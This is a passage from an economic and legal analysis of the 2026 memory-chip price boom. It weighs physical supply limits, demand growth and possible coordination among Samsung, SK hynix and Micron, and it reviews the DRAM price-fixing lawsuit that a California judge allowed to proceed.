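| Elasticity | Supply cut needed for an eightfold price, with unchanged demand | Growth in demand needed for the 4.2-fold price | Price increase from withholding a tenth of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 47% | 69% |
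| 0.5 | 65% | 126% | 23% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 365% | 11% |

Total DRAM supply did not fall by close to a third. Conventional supply may have shrunk as wafers moved to HBM, but in the earlier example, moving a tenth of all wafers reduced it by only 11%. A supply cut alone therefore cannot explain the boom in DRAM as a whole. It could explain much more of the increase for DDR4, since makers were closing whole lines.

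Demand growth of 47% is plausible. If data centres used half of all DRAM before the boom and their demand then doubled, total demand would rise by 50%.

This does not rule out that the makers held back supply. The low elasticity that makes demand a good explanation also means that a small amount of restraint raises the price sharply. At an elasticity of 0.2, withholding a tenth of supply raises it by 69%. If the makers withheld that much, the price would have risen 2.5-fold without the restraint, instead of 4.2-fold. Demand would still be the larger cause, but buyers would be overpaying by 69%.

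### Are physical limits enough?

SK hynix provides the best evidence that makers want to produce more and cannot. *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company planned to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026. A maker that wanted to restrict output would have little reason to fill a new factory within about 14 months of the factory's first clean room opening. SK hynix's next site, at Yongin, is not due to open until February 2027.

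Micron tried to get clean-room space faster by buying an existing factory. In January 2026 it signed a letter of intent to pay $1.8 billion for PSMC's factory at Tongluo in Taiwan, and TrendForce thought the purchase could increase DRAM supply in 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The deal supports Micron's claim that it lacks clean rooms, but it would also transfer a factory from a small rival to one of the big three.

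New chip generations add less supply than they used to. SK hynix told investors that more factories do not necessarily mean more supply, because HBM and advanced processes take more resources per bit. Samsung and SK hynix expect the shortage to last for years despite higher spending (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) seems to contradict this account. It reported that makers "continue to restrict shipments" and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. If total supply fell by 30%, the price should rise by 43% at an elasticity of 1, and about sixfold at 0.2. TrendForce expected prices to rise by only 10–15% in the fourth quarter, with more bits shipped. The 30–50% drop more likely applies to the supply left for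 buyers without long-term agreements. If a maker raises the share of output it reserves for contract customers from 50% to 70%, other buyers get 40% less, even if total output stays the same.

Physical limits are therefore a good explanation for low output in 2026, but they do not explain why the makers had so few clean rooms. The makers would have had to order clean rooms for 2026 around 2023. Samsung paused work on a new factory at Pyeongtaek in early 2024 and announced in November 2025 that it would resume, aiming to start production in 2028.

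### Did each maker have its own reasons to hold back?

Memory makers clearly cut investment in 2023, when the market was in a deep slump and nobody was paying for memory three years ahead. They spent much more once prices recovered.

| | Slump | Boom | Plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 8.3 trillion won (2023) | 27.5 trillion won (2025) | Much more than in 2026 |
| Micron, fiscal years | $7.0 billion (2023) | Over $25 billion (2026, forecast) | Over $50 billion |
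| All NAND makers | – | $23.6 billion (2026) | $29.9 billion |

SK hynix more than tripled its spending in two years, and Micron plans to spend about seven times as much as it did in its slump. These increases do not look like a joint refusal to invest, but it is harder to judge whether they are large enough. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027. If new generations add 10% to the bits on each wafer, wafer starts have to grow by about 14% to keep up. TrendForce expected only modest growth in wafer starts at the big three. The shortfall mostly reflects decisions from 2023 and 2024, so it is not good evidence of restraint in 2026.

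Short-run incentives also favour holding back supply. At a demand elasticity of 0.2, each of the big three could gain by shipping less, whatever the others did. Buyers respond more to price over the years it takes to build a factory, so all three would gain by building if prices stayed high.

Prices may not stay high. In June 2026 the investment bank Jefferies expected contract prices to rise by 40–50% in the third quarter. Revenue and shipments suggest that the average price rose by about 20%, although that average includes HBM and memory sold at prices agreed earlier. On 6 November TrendForce expected price increases to gain momentum in early 2027, but on 18 November it forecast a slower rise of 5–10% in the first quarter and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters of the year. A week later it lowered its forecast for 2027 revenue. Forecasts for the next quarter can change within two weeks,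 so a maker has reason to be careful about building a factory that would open in 2029. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

The makers' forecasts weaken this defence. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, and Samsung expects it to last through 2028 and be worse in 2027 than in 2026. A firm that believes this has little to gain by waiting for better information. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix also plans to return about 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026. By the earlier rough estimate, that is nearly enough to build and equip a factory like the first one at Yongin. Either builders and equipment suppliers cannot work any faster, or the company is less sure about 2030 than it tells investors.

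### NAND as a comparison

NAND makers faced the same AI boom, but their market has six large makers, while DRAM has three. The price of NAND per bit rose about 4.4-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the estimate for DRAM. Since prices can rise this much in a market with six large makers, the increase in DRAM prices is weak evidence that its three large makers coordinated. However, the two markets are not independent, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also earn about 60% of NAND revenue.

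China's YMTC expanded much faster than other NAND makers. According to Choi, its share of bits shipped rose by nearly four percentage points to 16% in a year when total shipments grew by 14%. YMTC's shipments must therefore have grown by about half, and everyone else's by about 9%. YMTC supplied more than two-fifths of the extra bits, despite export controls that limit which machines it can buy. This makes a general shortage of NAND machines less plausible. But YMTC must have ordered much of this capacity before the boom, and other makers were giving factory space to DRAM.

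NAND prices have started to fall. The contract price of a common chip used in memory cards and USB drives dropped by 8% in November to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). The drop is partly specific to that chip, because some customers had switched to other types of NAND. Spot prices fell more widely, by about 20% in two weeks, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026).

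Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027, and North American customers have not made up the difference. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by up to 5% in early 2027 and then more broadly, as supply grows by 25–30% (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). It also thinks YMTC has become more flexible in price negotiations (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

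NAND makers are raising investment by 26.7% in 2027, far less than prices have risen. This looked like restraint in the middle of the boom, but it looks more like good judgement now that prices are falling before the new capacity arrives. The size of the increase does not show what the makers were thinking when they set their budgets.

### Did smaller DRAM makers take the business?

The Taiwanese makers take some of the customers the big three turn away. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 59.9% at Nanya and 48.9% at Winbond, compared with 24.5% for the whole market, Evertiq reported. Part of the growth must have come from higher prices, so it does not show how many more chips the firms made.

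CXMT's share of revenue slipped from 10% in the second quarter to 9% in the third, but was still nearly twice as high as a year earlier. The company sells hardly any of the most expensive products, so its revenue share may fall while its share of bits rises. In July, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (Han, 2026) reported that prices of Chinese-made DDR5 chips were getting closer to those of the big makers' chips. CXMT and its dealers could evidently sell what they had without large discounts. A fringe short of chips would behave this way even if the big three were colluding.

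SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later, according to GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows*. A cartel that divided up the market would normally try to prevent such a change. But SK hynix sold more HBM than its rivals, and HBM prices rose more slowly than those of conventional DRAM, so its revenue share could have fallen even if it had kept every customer and made the same share of the chips. Shares of bits or wafers would be a better test.

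### The case for coordination

Physical limits do not explain several facts that could point to coordination. The big makers cut DDR4 production until DDR4 cost more per bit than DDR5. They kept using wafers for HBM after conventional DRAM became more profitable. They also committed much of their output to long-term agreements in the same year and on similar terms. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes contracts of three to five years across the industry.

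Such contracts can make restraint easier. A maker that expands has fewer customers to win if its rivals have already signed most of them until 2029 or later. Each maker can also see roughly how much its rivals have committed from what those rivals tell investors. But large buyers wanted the contracts too, because the contracts secured their supply and often capped the price. Guaranteed sales also encourage makers to build.

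Each of these facts has a reasonable innocent explanation, and the rapid increase in investment since 2023 is evidence against a joint plan to limit capacity. Samsung's delay in cutting production in 2022 also makes an agreement then less likely, although it is consistent with tacit coordination that Samsung eventually joined.

Physical limits probably explain most of the low output in 2026, and chipmakers' independent caution after the slump explains most of the missing factories. Tacit coordination may have added to the shortage, most plausibly in DDR4. These data contain no clear sign of an agreement, but they would not reveal one that withheld a few per cent of supply.

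### What the shortage means for AI hardware

Memory has become a large part of the cost of an AI system. At TrendForce's 2027 prices, the HBM4 in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes of it would cost about $6,900–12,700. The conventional memory may cost more. At the contract price of PC-grade DDR5, the 1.5 terabytes for each central processor in Nvidia's newest racks would have cost about $6,500 in October 2025 and $36,000 in September 2026. Server memory prices differ from PC memory prices, but they have also risen steeply.

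The shortage is also changing the design of accelerators. Nvidia has reportedly replaced some 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones, and SK hynix confirmed that customers were asking for fewer layers so that they could build more accelerators. Using 8 layers instead of 12 lets the same number of memory chips supply 50% more accelerators, but each accelerator has a third less memory unless the chips themselves hold more. SK hynix expects higher-capacity chips in the next generation to make up much of the difference.

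Delivery increasingly depends on having a long-term agreement. Makers serve data centres before PC and phone companies, and among data centres, those with long-term agreements have the most secure supply. A smaller AI company that wants to expand in 2027 has to compete for the remaining output or rent computing capacity from a larger company. When some Chinese cloud companies cut the server DRAM orders they had placed outside their long-term agreements, North American companies quickly bought that supply.

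Consumers and their suppliers are last in line for memory. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that graphics cards have become much more expensive as DRAM has grown scarce. Some Chinese manufacturers are postponing memory purchases because of the price (이데일리, *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류*, 2026). Even Samsung's phone division made an operating loss in the third quarter, while the company as a whole earned a record 107.4 trillion won.

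A shortage of one component can also reduce demand for another. Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for NAND drives partly because they could not get enough GPUs to make use of the extra storage.

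## The 2026 lawsuit and evidence of agreement beyond the numbers

On 14 November 2026 Noël Wise, a federal judge in northern California, refused to dismiss *Garciaguirre v. Samsung*, in which buyers accuse the three big makers of agreeing to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. Wise had to assume that the buyers' factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made an agreement plausible, so the buyers have not proved any of them. Some of the allegations concern conduct that does not appear in price or output data, such as the questions the makers asked their customers.

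### The complaint

Fourteen consumers and three small companies that assemble or distribute PCs filed the suit on 25 June 2026, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix drove up iPad prices* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged restraint. Federal law generally lets only direct buyers claim damages, and none of the plaintiffs bought directly from the makers. Any damages would therefore probably have to come under the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin, which the plaintiffs also cite. Both sides agree that the state claims succeed or fail with the federal one, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

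The buyers say the makers cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, announced their exit from DDR4 in the spring of 2025, and then failed to expand conventional output at record prices. In a competitive market, they argue, at least one maker would have produced more to win customers (TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026)). Vickers reported that the buyers also allege the makers rehired and rewarded executives who had gone to prison for the earlier cartel. If true, this gives investigators people to look into first, but it does not show new contact between rivals.

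LitNews reports an alleged price increase of 697% over 18 months, whereas accounts from June gave about 700% over four years. The period matters because a new site takes about three years to produce its first chips, so a maker could have responded to the price rise with a new site over four years but not over 18 months.

Samsung called the claims unfounded and SK hynix said it was reviewing them, according to TrendForce's *New DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron* (2026). In September the three companies jointly asked Wise to dismiss the case. They argued that the buyers were repeating claims the appeals court had rejected in 2022, and that new allegations about the AI boom did not fix the defects in those claims (MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026)). Wise accepted several of the companies' arguments but let the case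 continue. Tom's Hardware had expected it to end at this stage.

### Near-identical questions for customers

The buyers allege that all three makers began asking customers nearly the same questions in January 2026. Wise wrote that these questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

The press had already reported the change. Sources told Nikkei Asia that the makers wanted customers to disclose their own customers and order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). A buyer quoted in EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding* said the makers asked whom it would supply, how much, and whether its customers' demand was real.

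The companies answered that booming AI demand was the obvious explanation, and that the buyers had not alleged any exchange of information about vetting. Wise replied that the vetting began years after the AI boom, and that buyers do not need direct evidence of an exchange at this stage.

Her point about timing is weaker than it looks, because each maker had its own reason to start checking orders at about that time. A maker has little reason to question orders while it has plenty of stock. By January 2026 Samsung's DRAM inventory had fallen to about six weeks of supply, roughly half its usual level, and prices were about to rise by 80–90% in a single quarter, so customers had a strong reason to order more than they needed. The makers had also seen the effects of hoarding during the pandemic. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* recounts how customers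 overbooked and built up stockpiles, then stopped replacing them when their own sales fell.

The questions are also obvious, since anyone trying to stop hoarding would ask who the final customer is and how much it needs. The allegation therefore carries more weight if the forms share wording as well as topics.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 20% chance that the makers had an agreement. If their forms cover the same topics, and this would happen 80% of the time with an agreement and 50% of the time without one, the chance rises only to 29%. If the forms instead share odd phrases that are ten times as likely with an agreement as without one, the chance rises from 20% to 71%. The wording of the actual forms therefore matters a lot.

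Shared wording could still have an innocent source. A customer may have passed one maker's form to another, or the makers' lawyers may have adapted the same standard end-user statement, which chip exporters already collect because of export controls.

Even if the makers agreed on a questionnaire, they may not have agreed to restrict supply. Blocking speculative orders leaves more memory for other buyers, and Tom's Hardware wrote that it might slow price increases. But an agreed questionnaire would prove that rivals had discussed how to treat customers during a shortage. If they also shared the answers, each could see who was supplying whom. Members of the 1998–2002 cartel exchanged customers' sales figures for that purpose.

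### The exit from DDR4

According to the complaint, all three makers decided to leave DDR4 within the same quarter, while customers still used it widely. The companies replied that they had left "on different timelines" and feared Chinese competition. Wise noted that this fear "is not in the complaint" and that the companies had offered no other reason for leaving so suddenly.

Her objection is partly procedural. A company usually cannot win a motion to dismiss with facts from outside the complaint, but it can use them later, and some evidence supports the companies here. A Reuters story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a May 2024 letter in which Samsung warned buyers that it planned to stop making one type of DDR4 the following year. The letter predates the alleged joint exit by about a year, and rivals could have heard about it from shared customers. The same story reports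 that competition from CXMT and other Chinese makers pushed Samsung and SK hynix towards more profitable products. But the letter covered only one type of DDR4, so Samsung may have decided on the rest in the spring of 2025.

At that time DRAM prices had only begun to recover, so dropping DDR4, an old product that Chinese rivals were selling cheaply, probably looked sensible to each maker on its own. It is harder to explain why all three would keep phasing it out after it became more expensive per bit than DDR5. A maker that had already converted its lines could not easily go back, but one still running DDR4 lines had a reason to keep them longer.

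### Contracts, Crucial and delayed factories

Courts also look for actions that would make no sense without an agreement. Under the standard Wise applied, from the *Musical Instruments* case, an action must be so risky that no reasonable firm would take it alone. She thought several of the alleged actions met this standard at the pleading stage.

One piece of evidence was that all three makers allegedly signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused them to major buyers of conventional DRAM. A seller that expects prices to rise has a reason to refuse. If a customer offers $10 a chip for three years and the seller expects quarterly prices to average $14, the seller expects to bring in 40% more by refusing, even if rivals accept similar offers. *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts* (NewMaxx, February 2026) linked the shorter contracts to the two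 makers' growing power over prices. HBM is different because makers build it for a few large customers and want commitments before they start.

The refusals did not last either. By the spring of 2026, SK hynix was moving towards long-term DRAM agreements with Microsoft and Google, according to Bloomingbit's *AI Giants Seek Five-Year DRAM Deals With Samsung, SK Hynix*. Micron, which is not named in this allegation, had signed 16 five-year agreements by the time the buyers sued. Fortune (2026) reported that Micron's customers, including small automotive suppliers, had backed their purchase commitments with $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit and accepted minimum prices. This looks more like hard bargaining over terms than a joint policy of refusing contracts.

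But a seller may forecast $14 because it believes rivals will not expand. If that belief came from the rivals, the refusal would be evidence of an agreement.

Micron announced on 3 December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand for about 30 years. The buyers stress in their complaint, quoted in MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), that Micron did so "at the most profitable price point in its history". Micron said that it was cutting a lower-margin business to meet demand for AI memory. Both statements can be true. If Micron makes a record $6 of profit on a chip sold through Crucial but could make $9 by selling it to a data centre, it gains $3 by switching.

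Closing a sales channel also does not reduce the number of chips a company makes, and in this case it shifts supply from consumers to data centres. The closure is therefore weak evidence of an agreement to restrict total supply, and Micron did not need either rival to do anything for it to be profitable. The permanence of the closure gives the buyers a better argument, because Micron could have shipped less through Crucial for a year or two and kept the brand for the next slump, when it may need those customers again.

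The buyers also allege that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM factories. Wise compared this with a 1990 appeals ruling about oil companies, in which the court noted that "Changes in refinery capacity are not readily reversible". The comparison is imperfect, because postponing a factory is less risky than closing a refinery. The date of a delay matters more, because a maker acting alone could easily justify one when prices were collapsing in 2023 but would need a much better explanation in 2026.

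The makers' defenders point to their expansion plans. Samsung planned to spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research in 2026, 22% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung to Invest Record $73 Billion in AI Chip Comeback Bid* (2026). Because that total includes research and chips other than memory, it does not show how much DRAM capacity Samsung is adding. Wise also counted the failure to expand conventional output against the makers. But several executives told Nikkei Asia that nearly all major memory makers were already running at or near full capacity, according to KrASIA's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*. If the executives were right, the makers had little spare capacity to withhold in the short run.

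### Allegations that did not help the buyers

Wise discounted or declined to rely on five other points.

| Allegation | Her reason | Value to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The shift to HBM, taken alone | The buyers themselves said HBM was more profitable when the shift began | Little for the early years, more for late 2026, when a wafer of conventional DRAM could earn more |
| The exit from DDR3 | Micron kept making it | None as evidence of joint action |
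| Statements to investors | The appeals court found similar statements insufficient in 2022 | Some, since such statements can help rivals coordinate without an agreement |
| Meetings at trade conferences | The buyers did not say what the makers had exchanged | Little without names, dates and topics |
| A market with three large makers | Neutral | Makes tacit coordination easier, so high prices are weaker evidence of an agreement |

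She thought the conference allegations went further than those in the earlier case. But she read the 2022 ruling as leaving a trial judge almost no discretion to give such meetings weight unless the buyers can identify what the makers exchanged there.

### Why the case survived when the last one failed

Wise and the appeals court treated delays between firms' supply cuts differently, partly because they addressed different questions. In the earlier case, Micron and SK hynix allegedly restricted supply a quarter after Samsung, and the appeals court thought they might simply have followed it. In the new case, SK hynix and Micron announced cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung joined them on 7 April 2023, about four and a half months later. Wise found this was "not such an unreasonably long delay" that the cuts were no longer parallel.

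That finding does not show how the cuts came to be parallel. Samsung had longer to watch and copy its rivals than they had in 2016, and it was losing business to the same slump. The timing of the cuts is therefore no better evidence of an agreement than it was in the case that failed. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* quotes a comparison of the makers to "hawks flying in formation", but that description also fits companies that watch and copy each other without an agreement.

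The cases differ more in what the makers allegedly gave up. The earlier complaint described slower growth in supply, which the appeals court did not consider very risky. The new one includes moves that are harder to undo, such as closing a brand or postponing a factory. Such moves are better evidence of an agreement, but only if they depend on what rivals do. Crucial's closure and the contract refusals probably did not depend much on rivals' actions, but the factory delays may have.

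The earlier case had nothing like the questionnaires. Without them, the new complaint would rest mostly on investment and product decisions that each maker had a plausible reason to make on its own.

The ruling should not change an analyst's estimate much. Wise heard no witnesses and tested no evidence, so anyone who had already read the complaint learned little about the facts from her decision. The ruling matters in practice because it may give the buyers access to the makers' files.

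### What internal documents could show

The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December 2026, and Wise has set the first case management conference for 12 January 2027. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The makers' records could settle several questions that market data leave open.

| Question | Outside evidence | Internal evidence |
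|---|---|---|
| Did a maker leave DDR4 lines idle? | Falling shipments and rising prices | Wafer starts for each product and line |
| When did it decide to leave DDR4? | The date of the announcement | Budgets, drafts and minutes |
| Did it expect to gain by holding back alone? | A wide range of possible elasticities | Its own demand forecasts and profit per wafer |
| Why did it expect rivals not to expand? | Public statements and past behaviour | The source of that assumption in its investment plans |
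| Where did the vetting questions come from? | Similar forms | The first draft and the e-mail that brought it |

Internal forecasts are particularly useful because they show what a company believed before it knew the outcome. Suppose a maker calculates that delaying a factory will gain it $2 billion if its rivals also delay, but cost it $3 billion if they build. Delaying is worthwhile only if the maker thinks its rivals are at least 60% likely to delay too.

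Now suppose its March forecast puts that chance at 30%. At those odds, a delay would lose $1.5 billion on average, yet the board approves one in April, so something must have changed. If the file contains a news report that a rival has postponed its own factory, the maker was probably following that rival, which is legal. If it contains notes of a call in which the rival promised to postpone, the buyers have evidence of an agreement, even though the delay would look the same from outside in both cases.

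The forecasts could also help the makers. If a company's 2023 plan predicted years of weak demand and rejected a new factory regardless of what rivals did, that would be good evidence that the company held back independently, especially if it wrote the plan before anyone threatened to sue.

Documents are also limited as evidence. Few records of the old DRAM cartel's talks about output survive, and the containerboard buyers lost despite obtaining years of internal documents. Finding no incriminating documents would make an agreement less likely but would not rule it out. A suggestive e-mail may need a witness to explain it.

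### The incentive to confess

A company that took part in a cartel can supply that witness. Under its leniency programme, the US Justice Department does not criminally prosecute the first member that confesses and cooperates. Micron used the programme in the earlier DRAM case.

Confessing can also reduce what a company pays to buyers. Suppose a cartel of three makers overcharged its customers by $10 billion. Federal law lets direct buyers claim three times that, and a court can make any one member pay the full $30 billion, minus what the others have already paid in settlements. Under a 2004 law, a company that receives leniency and also helps the buyers owes only the actual damages on its own sales. If it made a fifth of the sales, it would owe about $2 billion.

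Any guilty company therefore has a reason to confess before a rival does, and more so once lawyers start reading its e-mails. If no maker has come forward after a year or two of discovery, an agreement would look less likely. The lack of a known applicant in late 2026 is much weaker evidence, because authorities usually keep applications secret at first and discovery has barely begun. With only three companies involved, each may also trust the others to stay quiet.

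### Official inquiries

No antitrust authority in the United States, South Korea, China or the European Union appears to have announced an inquiry in 2025 or 2026 into whether the three makers restricted DRAM supply.

South Korean prosecutors have opened two separate cases that are easily confused. In May 2026 they raided MK Electron, LT Metal and Duksan Hi-Metal over alleged collusion on materials for chipmakers, according to Financial News' *Prosecutors raid three SK hynix suppliers over alleged semiconductor materials collusion* (2026). SK hynix bought from these companies, so any overcharge would have harmed it. On 15 July prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas, which make the small interface chips that connect processors to memory. *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the raids as part of a wider international investigation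 into price fixing for those chips.

The American law firm Lieff Cabraser is seeking clients among companies that bought NAND directly from the makers, and it calls this search an "investigation". Its *NAND Flash Memory Antitrust Investigation* cites public statements since 2023 in which Micron and Western Digital predicted or signalled lower investment and production. Wise's ruling suggests that such statements would not be enough on their own.

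The lack of an official inquiry is only slight evidence that the makers are innocent. By the European Commission's dates, the earlier DRAM cartel had operated for almost four years before American investigators sent their first subpoenas in June 2002. The restraint alleged in the new case began about four years before Wise's ruling.
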